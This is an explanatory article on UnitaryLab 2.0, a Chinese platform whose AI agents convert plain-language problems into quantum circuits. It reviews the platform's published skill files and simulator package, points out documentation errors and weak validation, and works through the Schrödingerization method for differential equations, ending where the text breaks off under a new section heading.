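# UnitaryLab 2.0: an AI platform that turns plain language into quantum circuits

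## The release of UnitaryLab 2.0 and the basics of quantum circuits

UnitaryLab 2.0 is a quantum computing platform from Youshu Quantum (Shanghai Youshu Quantum Technology, 上海酉术量子科技有限公司), which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in 2025. Users describe a mathematical or engineering problem in ordinary language. AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and operate other software, then choose an algorithm, build a quantum circuit, run it and present the result. The company focuses on differential equations, which engineers and analysts use to model heat, waves, fluids and the prices of financial options.

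The company unveiled version 2.0 on 15 May 2026. International coverage followed on 3 June, when Kong (2026) reported the release in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI lets everyday users command quantum computing with natural language*. According to the company, users do not need to understand quantum circuits or write code. Its chief executive, Zhang Lei, told the Shanghai Observer that the aim was to make quantum scientific computing "an accessible and universal technology for everyone".

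Youshu Quantum also called the platform the world's first agent-driven one. Such claims are hard to settle and do not matter much. On 8 July, less than two months later, the Beijing company Guoguang Liangchao (国光量超) released QuantaMate OS, which 光明网's *首个面向量子计算的多智能体操作系统发布* (2026) presented as the first in China to bring a multi-agent architecture to quantum computing. Both claims can be true only if "agent-driven" and "multi-agent" mean different things.

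### From university software to company product

The software is older than the May announcement. Shi Jin and Nana Liu lead the teams at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that developed its core method, Schrödingerization, which rewrites a linear differential equation in a form that a quantum computer can run. By August 2025 the group was distributing a program. Its installation slides, UnitaryLab (2025), were for CEMRACS, a French summer school in applied mathematics, and covered Mac, PC and Linux. Users emailed a device number to a university address and received an activation code within 24 hours. The slides also gave Liu's address for anyone who had a quantum algorithm to add.

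The official launch of version 1.0 followed in November, but sources differ on the date. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *The World's First—Officially Launched by SJTU* (2025) gives 22 November. iChongqing's *Quantum Leap in Chongqing Boosts Computing for Finance, Energy and Healthcare* (2025) puts the platform's debut on 29 November at the Chongqing Science Hall. These were most likely two events, the first being the launch, because Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveils user-friendly quantum computing platform* (2025) includes a photograph of the launch ceremony and is dated 25 November.

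The organization credited as the developer also changed with the venue. According to *全球首款量子科学计算平台“UnitaryLab 1.0”在渝亮相* (雍, 2025), Jin said in Chongqing that the developer was the university's Chongqing Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which Jin heads. At the same forum, Youshu Quantum signed a cooperation agreement with the institute as an outside partner.

Version 1.0 had a library of common equations, including the Black–Scholes equation for option prices and the elastic wave equations that geologists use in exploration. Users entered the parameters of their problem in a form, and the software did the conversion and the calculation. It could simulate circuits on an ordinary office computer or, the university said, connect to real quantum machines. The theoretical speedups given at launch ranged from sixfold to more than a trillionfold, depending on the number of dimensions. Zhang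 Lei directed the platform, and Hu Junpeng led the software development.

Zhang and Hu are also the company's founders, according to 投资界's *首发|酉术量子完成天使轮融资，上海交大团队破解量子计算“翻译”难题* (2026), an article from a Chinese investment news outlet. Zhang is a professor at the university and a former gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They took the company's name from 酉变换, the Chinese term for a unitary transformation. The company released version 2.0 in May and a public beta of version 2.5 in September, and it closed three funding rounds between June and November. The article was published the day the company announced the third round and reads in places like the company's own account, so it is more reliable for dates and names than for judgments of merit. 梁 (2026) reported in *六款AI创新平台与产品在渝集中发布 岐黄智算联合实验室* that Hu, by then chief technology officer, introduced the company's teaching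 product, UnitaryClass, at another Chongqing forum on 28 November 2026.

Replacing a form with a plain-language description means that the software has to choose the equation. A user who fills in a form for the Black–Scholes equation has already made that choice, while one who types a paragraph about a cooling engine block leaves it to the software. If the software chooses wrongly, the user gets a valid solution to the wrong equation.

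### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has a state that combines the two:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

The brackets are physicists' notation for a state. The numbers a and b are called amplitudes, and they can be negative or complex. We can't read them directly, but a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², so |a|² + |b|² must equal 1. After the measurement, the qubit is in the state matching the result, and the original amplitudes are lost.

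Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three qubits have eight, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Most of the hope for quantum computers comes from this doubling, but people often misunderstand it, since measuring n qubits still returns only n ordinary bits.

A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits. Mathematically, it is a matrix that multiplies the list of amplitudes, and quantum mechanics requires this matrix to be unitary. A matrix U is unitary if U†U = I, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and U† is the conjugate transpose of U (U with its rows and columns swapped and the sign of every imaginary part reversed). The probabilities therefore still add up to 1 after the gate, and applying U† undoes it. A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates ending in measurement. The gates multiply together into one large unitary matrix,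 so everything in the circuit is reversible except the final measurement.

### A circuit with two gates

The quick-start example in UnitaryLab's Python package is one of the smallest circuits that can produce a uniquely quantum effect. It has two qubits, numbered 0 and 1, and two gates.

The Hadamard gate acts on one qubit. It turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The controlled-NOT gate acts on two qubits and flips the target if the control is 1, otherwise leaving it unchanged. In the example, a Hadamard gate acts on qubit 0, followed by a controlled-NOT with qubit 0 as control and qubit 1 as target.

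Both qubits start at 0. The table gives the amplitude of each outcome at each stage, with qubit 1 as the left digit and qubit 0 as the right.

| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the Hadamard gate on qubit 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| After the controlled-NOT | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |

The number 0.707 is 1/√2. The Hadamard gate splits the starting amplitude between 00 and 01. The controlled-NOT leaves 00 unchanged because the control is 0, and turns 01 into 11 because the control is 1. Squaring the amplitudes in the last row gives a probability of one half for 00, one half for 11, and zero for the other two. Each qubit is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1, but the two results always match. Physicists call such a pair entangled.

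*Unitary*, a software documentation page from the Chinese quantum computer maker Origin Quantum, uses the same two gates and shows the circuit's whole matrix. Its first column, for the starting state 00, holds the same four numbers as the last row of the table. For the second column, which belongs to the starting state 01, a calculation by hand gives 0.707 for 00 and −0.707 for 11. The probabilities are the same as for the first column, but the minus sign affects what happens next. Applying the controlled-NOT and then the Hadamard gate again returns the first state to 00 and the second to 01, both with certainty. In each case, two contributions to one outcome cancel and two contributions to the other add up. Quantum algorithms arrange such cancellations to make wrong answers unlikely.

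The form of the result depends on the backend, which executes the circuit. A simulator is an ordinary program that calculates what the circuit would do, so it can print the amplitudes, as UnitaryLab's example does. A quantum machine gives one outcome per run. After 1,000 runs of this circuit, a perfect machine would show about 500 cases of 00 and 500 of 11, give or take about 16, and a real one would also show some 01s and 10s from noise. The drawback of a simulator is that it has to store every amplitude. At 16 bytes each, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes and 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes.

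### Differential equations on a grid

A partial differential equation, or PDE, describes how a quantity varies over space and time. The heat equation is the standard first example. For temperature u along a thin rod it reads

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

where α depends on the material. In words, each point warms or cools according to how its temperature compares with that of its immediate surroundings.

Few PDEs from real engineering have a solution that anyone can write down as a formula, so computers approximate them. The usual way is to cut space into a grid of points and time into short steps. For the rod, one simple rule computes the new temperature at each point from the old ones:

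new = old + r × (left neighbor + right neighbor − 2 × old)

with r = αΔt/Δx², where Δt is the time step and Δx the spacing of the grid. Take five points at 0, 0, 100, 0 and 0 degrees, and let r be one quarter. After one step they stand at 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0. The heat has begun to spread.

That is easy for five points, but the number of points multiplies with each added dimension. Shanghai Jiao Tong University based its speedup figures for version 1.0 on 128 points per dimension. In three dimensions, that makes about 2.1 million points, and storing one number at each takes 17 megabytes, which a laptop can hold. Five dimensions require 34 billion points and 275 gigabytes. Nine require 9.2 × 10¹⁸ points and about 74 billion gigabytes. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. It affects practical problems such as pricing an option that depends on nine shares, where each share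 adds a dimension.

A finer grid also takes longer to compute. The simple rule above becomes unstable if r is too large, so halving the spacing means cutting the time step to a quarter. In three dimensions, that means eight times the points and four times the steps, or 32 times the work. Other rules allow longer steps but require more calculation at each one.

Storing the temperatures as amplitudes would take only 63 qubits for the nine-dimensional grid, because seven qubits have 2⁷ = 128 amplitudes, one for every grid point along one dimension. But measuring the qubits returns a single grid point at random, not the table of temperatures, so a user can hope to get only certain summary figures efficiently. Another problem is that gates are unitary and heat flow is not. A unitary operation would keep the sum of the squared temperatures the same, but in the five-point example the step reduces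 it from 10,000 to 3,750. Rescaling does not help, because sharp peaks fade faster than gentle slopes and no single factor suits both.

投资界's article traces the company's origin to this mismatch. According to the article, equations from fluid dynamics, weather, finance and electromagnetism describe systems that lose energy or information over time, while a quantum computer can carry out only steps that lose none. This is slightly too general, since light in empty space conserves energy, but it is correct for heat, friction and option prices. Schrödingerization is the group's method for resolving the mismatch.

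The mathematics is available, but quantum computers are not ready for problems of this size. Tilman Pfau, a physicist at the University of Stuttgart, told a forum in Shanghai in September 2026 that truly practical and powerful quantum computers were still a long way off, as 上海科技's *打开量子“黑盒”，AI与量子在上海寻找共创接口* (2026) reported. 投资界, which is friendly to the company, also described the whole industry as still testing principles and demonstrating applications. A simulator cannot fill the gap, because simulating 63 qubits in full would require storing as many numbers as the nine-dimensional grid has points, which is the problem the quantum computer was supposed to remove.

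### Agents

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a code runner, a circuit simulator or a search engine. The program gives the model a goal and a list of the available tools. The model writes a request to use one, the program carries it out and returns the output, and the model picks the next step. If code crashes, the model gets the error message and can try again.

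Several agents can share a job, as in QuantaMate OS, where, according to 光明网, a researcher states what to optimize and six assistants work in turn. They collect the literature, draft and compare plans, write the code, submit it to a quantum machine, analyze the output, and check the terminology of the write-up. They can also review one another's work and ask the researcher to confirm a step. The amount of help such systems need varies. Researchers at Pasqal, a French quantum computing company, built an agent that writes programs from English instructions and runs them on a real quantum computer. In one of three tests, each based on a physics paper, the agent needed a good deal of guidance to reach a physically sensible result, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码*.

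The loop is good at catching crashes but much worse at catching programs that run smoothly and compute the wrong thing, which is a very easy mistake to make in quantum programming. Suppose an agent writes the two-gate circuit above but swaps control and target in the controlled-NOT. Qubit 1 is now the control, and since it is 0, the gate never flips qubit 0. The measurements come out as 00 and 01, each half the time. The program gives no error message, and the histogram has the same two even bars as before with one label changed. Anyone who knows the right answer will spot the mistake, but Youshu Quantum designed UnitaryLab 2.0 for people who need not know how to read a circuit and who don't already have the solutions to their equations.

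### Kinds of evidence

The platform therefore has to get the equation, the algorithm, the circuit, the run and the explanation right. The evidence that it does varies widely in quality. Statements by Youshu Quantum, and press reports that repeat them, establish what the company says it has built. Its published software is stronger evidence because outsiders can read and run it. The theorems behind Schrödingerization are the strongest evidence, but they apply to a method under stated assumptions, and the code that implements it could still be faulty. The speedup figures are calculations, and their reliability depends on whether they count all the computing resources required.

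Running a circuit on a quantum machine proves that it executed there. To show that the circuit is useful, researchers also need to compare its result with a known solution and its run time with that of an ordinary computer. Rival systems help show what agents can do in this field. The most direct evidence of how well language models turn words into circuits comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give the models many quantum programming tasks with known answers and count how many they get right. However, one system's score is only a rough guide to how another will perform.

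## What the company's statements and published software show

Youshu Quantum has described the whole workflow of UnitaryLab 2.0 in a few sentences and published some of the surrounding software, which is much more detailed. The statements and software together give a fair picture of the middle of the workflow, where an algorithm becomes a circuit and runs on a simulator, but a poor one of how the platform interprets a plain-language request and explains the answer, the parts that set version 2.0 apart.

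Kong reports that, according to the company, the agents choose and run the algorithm, schedule computing resources and present the result. 投资界 reports that NVIDIA selected the workflow as an official success story, but a search found no NVIDIA page about it.

The detail comes from quantum-skills, a set of text files that AI agents read before starting a task. Programmers call such files skills. SkillsCat, a public registry, listed the set under the account name unitarylab by early June 2026. 投资界 describes quantum-skills as the company's own tool and reports that it has been added to 书生·端砚, a platform of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. None of this establishes that the agents inside UnitaryLab 2.0 read the same files. The company is unlikely to have written an unrelated set for its own agents, but the two sets could differ a good deal.

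### Two ways in

Most of the publicity concerns the first way to use the platform, a dialogue with an agent. The second is for programmers. A photo caption in Kong's article mentions a "lightweight interface" that saves researchers and developers from building a quantum environment from scratch. The public software that fits this description is unitarylab, a Python programming kit, together with quantum-skills. Each installs with one command, and several of the skills include a one-line command that runs a finished example.

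Users of the programming kit pick the algorithm, set its parameters and get back numbers and files to inspect, while users of the dialogue depend on the agent for all of that. Youshu Quantum also sells the dialogue as part of UnitarySpark, a desktop system for research teams that combines the agents with a graphics-chip simulator and a connection to outside quantum machines.

### From a description to an algorithm

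The first stage has to turn a paragraph of ordinary language into a complete mathematical problem. For the cooling engine block, that means the heat equation, the shape of the block, the value of α for the metal, the starting temperatures, and a rule for how air or water carries heat away from the surface. The South China Morning Post article lists Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields, among its keywords. An antenna problem based on those equations would also need a rule for waves that reach the edge of the grid. Few users will mention everything, and the agent can ask for what is missing, look it up or guess. A search found no account of which UnitaryLab 2.0 does.

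The published skills are little help here, because they start from requests that are already technical. UnitaryLab's *Quantum Skills Root Entrypoint*, the first file an agent opens, sorts requests by their wording. "Solve PDE with Schrodingerization" leads to one folder, and a request to implement HHL, a quantum method for systems of linear equations, leads to another. Only someone who already knows the method would phrase a request that way. A good language model can connect an engine block to the heat equation without instructions, but that step then depends on the model's general knowledge.

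Once the problem is in technical form, the instructions require an agent to read four files in order before it writes any code. For heat in a thin rod, these are the root file, the index of algorithms, the index for Schrödingerization and the guide for the one-dimensional heat equation. The rule makes the agent work from the company's instructions instead of its memory, which is sensible because models often get the commands of little-known software wrong.

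The root file divides the library into nine categories, including basic routines, linear systems, code-breaking and error correction, and lists about thirty methods. At least one, NumPyEigensolver, is an ordinary calculation with no quantum circuit.

The software gives little guidance on choosing among these methods. A differential equation on a grid can become a system of linear equations, so both HHL and Schrödingerization are candidates. The root file sends all differential equations to Schrödingerization, the founders' own specialty. That route then leads to Hamiltonian simulation, which uses a quantum computer to reproduce how a quantum system evolves. The library offers five methods for this. Trotter–Suzuki, for example, breaks the evolution into many short steps in a fixed pattern, while qDRIFT picks the steps at random. The choice can greatly change the number of gates, but the selection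 guidance in UnitaryLab's *Hamiltonian Simulation* only matches each method's name to its file, such as Trotter to the Trotter guide, so it doesn't help an agent decide which method to use.

The routing rules also don't check whether the problem needs a quantum algorithm. For example, an engineer working on the heat equation for a thin rod would want to know first that an ordinary laptop can solve it almost instantly.

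### From an algorithm to a circuit

The next stage turns a method and its parameters into a sequence of gates. In the published software, the agent usually doesn't have to place the gates itself. It calls a ready-made program from the library, which builds the circuit. This makes a mistake such as the swapped controlled-NOT less likely, since the company's programmers have already placed the gates. The agent still has to pick the right program and give it the right inputs.

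UnitaryLab's *Taylor Hamiltonian Simulation Skill Guide* describes one such program from start to finish. A quantum system has a matrix H, its Hamiltonian, which represents its energy. Letting the system evolve for a time t multiplies its amplitudes by the unitary matrix e^(−iHt), and the program's job is to build a circuit that does nearly the same. The user or agent supplies H, t, a target error and the number of terms to keep in the approximation. In the guide's smallest example there is one qubit, t is 1, and H has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The program proceeds as follows:

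1. It checks that H equals its own conjugate transpose, as every Hamiltonian must.
2. It cuts the time into slices. The largest eigenvalue of H is about 3.62. The program multiplies this by t, divides by 0.5, rounds down and adds one, which gives eight slices.
3. It rewrites H as a weighted sum of simple gates. Here H = 2.5 I + X − 0.5 Z, where X swaps 0 and 1, and Z reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1.
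4. For each slice, it replaces the exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series, 1 − iHt/8 − (Ht/8)²/2 and so on, up to the fifteenth power.
5. It multiplies the eight slices together, collects the terms into one weighted sum of gates, and builds a circuit for that sum.

The last step can fail on a quantum machine. A circuit can multiply gates together but can't add them directly. According to UnitaryLab's *Linear Combination of Unitaries (LCU)*, the circuit uses extra qubits to apply the sum and succeeds only with a certain probability. For this example, a hand calculation gives a probability of about 37% per run, unless further gates raise it. The user would have to discard the failed runs. The simulator program reads the answer from the circuit's full matrix and rescales it, so its results don't show these failures.

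Some circuit designs for the company's main business are also public. *Quantum Circuits for partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation*, a paper in the journal *Quantum*, gives detailed constructions for the heat equation and for the advection equation, which describes how a flow carries something along. Outsiders can therefore check the method for these two equations on paper without reading the platform's code.

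### Choosing a backend and running the circuit

The company's phrase "resource scheduling" presumably covers the choice between simulators and quantum machines. The published skills cover only the choice among simulators. UnitaryLab's *Quantum Simulators* makes the company's own simulator the default and IBM's Qiskit the fallback. It reserves PennyLane, a package from the Canadian company Xanadu, for tasks that repeatedly adjust a circuit's settings using gradients. The guide suggests Qiskit to people who plan to move to IBM's machines, but the root file's map of the package has no entry for connecting to any quantum machine.

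The platform must have some further rule for when to send a job to a quantum computer, because Youshu Quantum has partners that make quantum hardware. A search found no description of that rule, or of whether the platform tells users which backend produced an answer. Users of a quantum computing platform may well assume that a quantum computer answered their question.

UnitaryLab's *Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm (QAOA)* gives the clearest view of a run. The task is Max-Cut, which means splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the default six-point network, points 0 to 3 form a square, point 4 is linked to point 0, and point 5 is linked to point 1. A reader can solve this by eye. Putting points 0, 2 and 5 in one group and 1, 3 and 4 in the other cuts all six links.

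The program uses one qubit per point and a circuit with eight adjustable angles. It simulates the circuit and computes a score from the amplitudes. An ordinary optimization routine then uses the score to adjust the angles. After at most 100 rounds, the program takes the most probable outcome as its answer. On a quantum machine, the user would have to estimate the score from many runs. The guide states that the program's readout differs from full measurement sampling.

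Before the first round, the program also builds the whole scoring matrix and uses ordinary linear algebra to find the best possible score. This is useful for teaching because it gives students an exact answer to compare against. But building the matrix makes the guide's stated practical limit of about 20 qubits look wrong. A simulated state of 20 qubits takes only 17 megabytes, while the full matrix described would take about 18 terabytes. On a laptop, the program as described would run out of memory at around 15 qubits.

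### Explanations, plots and checks

The final stage should turn raw output into an answer for the user. The published Taylor program saves a circuit diagram and a text report, and the QAOA program draws the circuit, the progress of the optimization and the divided network. The instructions for explaining these results are brief. Under the root file, the agent should base its code on the detailed guides and keep its response focused on the user's task. The file doesn't cover how to express doubt or how to tell an engineer what a number means for the engine.

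To check results, UnitaryLab requires every algorithm example to run on a simulator and report at least one "validation signal". This can be a comparison with a known answer, but it can also be just the amplitudes or the measurement probabilities. The circuit with the swapped controlled-NOT would pass even though it is the wrong circuit, because it runs and correctly reports its own measurement probabilities.

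The Taylor program has a better check. It computes e^(−iHt) again with SciPy, a standard scientific library, and reports how far its own matrix is from the exact one. This would expose most faults in the circuit, but not a mistake in H, because both calculations start from the same H. The check works only for problems much smaller than those that need a quantum computer, because a single matrix takes 17 megabytes for 10 qubits, 17 gigabytes for 15 and 18 terabytes for 20.

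Even this careful guide contains a mistake. It suggests an experiment with nine runs, in which the user sets the number of Taylor terms to 5, 10 and 15 for each of three times, and it predicts that more terms will reduce the error. But the program adjusts the number internally. For the experiment's target error, the guide's formula gives at least 28 terms, which a fixed cap then reduces to 15. All nine runs would therefore use 15 terms, regardless of the user's setting. Accuracy would not suffer, since 15 is more than enough for such short slices, but an agent writing up the experiment might repeat the predicted trend without checking the results.

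### The unitarylab package

The simulator behind these examples is the unitarylab package. By 23 May 2026, version 1.0.1 was available on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The package lets a programmer create a circuit, add gates, run it, print the resulting state and draw a diagram. The release has twelve files, covering three versions of Python on Windows, Linux and two kinds of Mac.

Each of the twelve is built for a particular system and contains compiled code. PyPI lists no source distribution for the release, so outsiders can run the simulator far more easily than they can read its code. The skills partly make up for this, since the QAOA guide includes a simplified reconstruction of its program. The package has a custom license. Its Chinese text is authoritative, and the English version is for reference only. It is worth reading the Chinese text before publishing test results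 or building a product on the package.

The documentation is careless in places. The installation command on UnitaryLab's package page misspells the package's name as "unitarlab", so anyone who copies it will get an error or, if a stranger has registered that name, install the stranger's software. The first code example crashes because it uses a variable before defining it, although the shorter version below it avoids the problem. An agent that runs its own code would notice the crash and probably fix it.

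Differences between versions could cause subtler problems. UnitaryLab's simulator guide lists installation files for version 0.1.0 and requires Python 3.11, while the PyPI release also supports 3.10 and 3.12. According to the PyPI documentation, running a circuit returns an object that contains the state, but the QAOA guide's code treats the returned object as the state itself. The guides may be older than the package, and an agent told to follow them exactly would be using instructions that don't match it.

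Anyone can use the package to test the simulator by building circuits with known results, comparing the output with Qiskit's, and measuring how time and memory use grow with the number of qubits. Passing all these tests would be good evidence that the simulator works. The tests can't evaluate the agents, because the package starts from a circuit that somebody has already written.

### What outsiders still need

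The table sets out what an outsider would need in order to judge the platform and how much of it is public.

| Detail | What is public |
|---|---|
| Language model | 投资界 names none, and a search found no other statement |
| Size of the algorithm library | About thirty named methods in quantum-skills; no figure found for the platform |
| Rule for choosing an algorithm | Routing by wording in quantum-skills; no rule found for the platform |
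| Error rates | None found |
| How the agents check results | The validation rule in quantum-skills; nothing found for the platform |
| Price | No price found for UnitaryLab; UnitarySpark suits budgets of around 100,000 yuan, according to 投资界 |
| Access | A public beta of version 2.5, released in September 2026 |
| Source code | No source distribution for version 1.0.1 of the simulator |

The missing error rates matter most. If, hypothetically, the platform got each of its five jobs (the equation, the algorithm, the circuit, the run and the explanation) right 95% of the time, and mistakes in one were independent of mistakes in the others, the whole chain would be right only 77% of the time. A successful demonstration of any one stage is therefore weak evidence that the complete service is reliable. The name of the language model also matters, because models differ widely and companies replace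 them often. Without it, a customer cannot tell whether a test of version 2.0 still applies to 2.5.

Researchers could fill part of the gap without the company's help by giving the quantum-skills files and the simulator to a language model of their choice, setting it problems with known solutions and counting the correct answers. The score would apply only to that model with those files. To test UnitaryLab itself, they would have to give the same problems to the public beta, and they should describe each problem as an engineer would, without naming the equation.

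## How Schrödingerization turns an equation into a quantum circuit

Gates preserve the sum of the squared amplitudes, while heat flow and friction reduce it, so gates alone cannot reproduce a cooling rod. The usual solution is to make the shrinking operation part of a larger unitary operation that uses extra qubits. *UNITARIA* (Deiml, Hüttenhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this called block encoding, in which a unitary matrix contains the desired matrix, divided by a scaling factor, as one of its blocks. The paper calls building one by hand tedious and error-prone. Schrödingerization derives its larger operation from the differential equation by adding one variable.

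*Quantum simulation of partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation* (Jin, Liu and Yu, 2022) introduced the method and appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2024. A longer technical companion by the same three people covers more equations. Treating time as an imaginary number is a simpler way to turn the heat equation into Schrödinger's equation, but the two solutions agree only once they have stopped changing. Converting between them before then requires extensive measurements at every small step.

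The explicit circuits come from *Quantum Circuits for partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation*, by Junpeng Hu, Shi Jin, Nana Liu and Lei Zhang. Hu and Zhang are almost certainly Youshu Quantum's chief technology officer and chief executive. The paper lists only their university addresses, but they have the same names as the two leaders of version 1.0, which the university built around this method.

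### The derivation

Cutting space into a grid turns a linear PDE into

du/dt = Au

where u is the list of values at the grid points and A is a matrix. Any such matrix splits into two parts:

A = H₁ + iH₂, with H₁ = (A + A†)/2 and H₂ = (A − A†)/(2i)

Both H₁ and H₂ are Hermitian, meaning each equals its own conjugate transpose. H₁ makes the solution grow or shrink, and H₂ moves it around without changing its size. For a weight on a spring with friction γ, the position x and velocity v obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x − γv. H₁ contains only the friction, and H₂ only the exchange between position and velocity. *Quantum simulation of classical RCL circuits via complexification and Schrödingerization* (2026) applies the method to the electrical version of this system, in which a resistor takes the place of friction.

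Assume for now that H₁ has no positive eigenvalues, so nothing grows. Introduce a new variable p, which has no physical meaning, and for p above 0 define

w = e^(−p) u

Differentiating w with respect to p only reverses its sign, so dw/dp = −w. This allows −H₁ dw/dp to replace H₁w:

dw/dt = −H₁ dw/dp + iH₂w

The last step is a Fourier transform in p, which writes w as a sum of waves e^(ikp). Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies it by ik, so its coefficient ŵ obeys

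dŵ/dt = −i(kH₁ − H₂)ŵ

For each k, this is Schrödinger's equation with the Hamiltonian kH₁ − H₂. H₁ and H₂ are Hermitian and k is real, so the Hamiltonian is Hermitian too. The evolution is therefore unitary, and a quantum computer can carry it out.

### Decay becomes movement

The simplest test is du/dt = −u with u(0) = 1, whose solution is e^(−t). Here A is just the number −1, so H₁ = −1 and H₂ = 0, and the equation for w becomes dw/dt = dw/dp. Its solutions slide to the left along p at speed 1 without changing shape, so for p above 0

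w = e^(−(p + t))

At t = 1 and p = 0.5, w is e^(−1.5) = 0.223. Multiplying by e^(0.5) returns 0.368, which is e^(−1), the correct answer.

Sliding a profile doesn't change its total squared size, so a unitary operation can do it. But this profile slopes downward to the right, so as it slides left, its value at any fixed positive p falls at the same rate as u decays. In a larger system with H₂ = 0, such as heat on a grid, the solution is a sum of patterns called modes, each with its own decay rate. Each mode's profile slides at a speed equal to that rate.

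The Fourier transform also needs values for negative p, where e^(−p) would grow without limit. Jin and colleagues therefore start from e^(−|p|), which peaks at 0 and decays symmetrically on both sides. The left half is artificial, but it doesn't affect the values at positive p as long as everything moves left. This requires the assumption about the eigenvalues of H₁, because a positive eigenvalue would send part of the profile to the right.

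### A circuit for two cells

Take two pieces of metal that exchange heat only with each other, the first at temperature 1 and the second at 0. Each warms or cools at a rate equal to the difference between them, which gives

A = X − I

The rows of this matrix are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The total heat stays at 1 and the temperature difference shrinks as e^(−2t), so at t = 1 the temperatures are 0.568 and 0.432. The circuit should reproduce these numbers.

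One qubit stores the two temperatures as its amplitudes for 0 and 1. A is symmetric, so H₁ = A and H₂ = 0, and the evolution for frequency k is

e^(−ik(X − I)t) = e^(ikt) × e^(−iktX)

The first factor is a phase, a complex number of size 1. The circuit has to include it because it varies with frequency and moves the profile along p, whereas a phase common to the whole state would have no effect. The second factor is an X rotation by the angle 2kt, a standard gate.

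Let six more qubits represent 64 values of p, from −8 up to 7.75 in steps of a quarter. The circuit then works as follows:

1. Set the cell qubit to |0⟩, which stands for temperatures (1, 0), and load the other six with amplitudes proportional to e^(−|p|).
2. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to the six qubits. They now hold an amplitude for each frequency instead of each value of p.
3. Apply the evolution to the cell qubit, with the frequency qubits as controls.
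4. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which brings back p.
5. Measure p. If it is positive, measure the cell qubit, and otherwise discard the run.

Step 3 applies a different rotation for each of the 64 frequencies, but it needs only one controlled rotation per frequency qubit. A binary number is a sum of contributions from its bits, and rotations about the same axis add up, so each qubit can control the rotation for its own bit. At t = 1, the lowest qubit controls a rotation by π/4, and the angle doubles with each higher qubit. Each frequency qubit also gets a phase gate with half its rotation angle. With the numbers chosen here, the gates for the three highest qubits cancel out, leaving three rotations and three phase gates between the Fourier transforms.

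All 64 frequencies evolve together in one run. *Resource-efficient quantum simulation of transport phenomena via Hamiltonian embedding* (2026) uses Schrödingerization because the method needs only one circuit.

The table shows the two cells' amplitudes just before the measurement, up to a common scale, and the result of multiplying them by e^p.

| p | Amplitudes of cells 1 and 2 | After multiplying by e^p |
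|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.368, 0.000 | 0.135, 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.344, 0.262 | 0.568, 0.432 |
| 1.5 | 0.127, 0.096 | 0.568, 0.432 |

Negative values of p give meaningless results, as expected, while the two positive values give matching results. Anyone using a simulator can therefore check a circuit by comparing its results at the two positive values. Suppose a programmer includes all six rotations but forgets the phase gates. At p = 0.5, the faulty circuit gives temperatures of 0.684 and 0.316, which add up to 1 and look reasonable. At p = 1.5, it gives 1.543 and 1.175, and the mismatch reveals the mistake.

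A quantum computer can skip the multiplication by e^p because measuring any positive p leaves the cell qubit with amplitudes in the right ratio. The user keeps only the runs with a positive p, and 63% of these give cell 1 and 37% give cell 2. These probabilities are the squares of the amplitudes, so the user takes square roots to get a temperature ratio of 1.31 to 1. The total heat is 1, so the temperatures are 0.568 and 0.432. Of 1,000 runs, roughly 200 to 250 would give a positive p, depending on how fine the p grid is, which is enough to estimate the first temperature to within about 0.02.

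### Why successful runs become rarer

At the start, half of the symmetric profile lies at positive p. As the solution decays, the profile slides left and less of it remains there. Hu and colleagues calculate the probability of each value of p. Adding these up over the positive values gives, on a fine grid,

probability of success = ½ × ‖u(T)‖² / ‖u(0)‖²

where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared values and T is the final time. The table applies this formula to the single decaying value, the two cells, and the same two cells with their outer ends held at zero degrees, for which A = X − 2I.

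| Time | du/dt = −u | Two insulated cells | Two cells with cold ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.92% | 25.0% | 0.46% |
| 5 | 0.0023% | 25.0% | 0.0011% |

The insulated cells stop losing probability once their temperatures are equal, because heat then stops flowing. For the single decaying value, only about one run in 44,000 succeeds at t = 5.

Part of this loss is avoidable. The matrix X − 2I differs from X − I only by −I, which multiplies the whole solution by e^(−t). A user can run the insulated circuit, with its 25% success rate, and multiply the result by e^(−t) afterward. The same method works for any problem whose slowest decay rate is known. However, the faster modes still shrink relative to the slowest one, so the information they carry about the starting state is still lost.

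Amplitude amplification, a standard quantum routine, reduces the number of repetitions needed. It raises the probability of the wanted outcome over repeated rounds, and the number of rounds grows with ‖u(0)‖/‖u(T)‖ instead of its square. For the single decaying value at t = 5, that means a couple of hundred rounds instead of 44,000 separate runs. But the rounds must run one after another in a single long circuit, so noise has more time to build up.

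Other methods have a similar problem. According to Deiml and colleagues, the success probability of a block encoding is at most the square of the ratio of the matrix's norm to the encoding's scaling factor. That factor depends on the circuit, so it can't be chosen freely.

### Errors from the p grid

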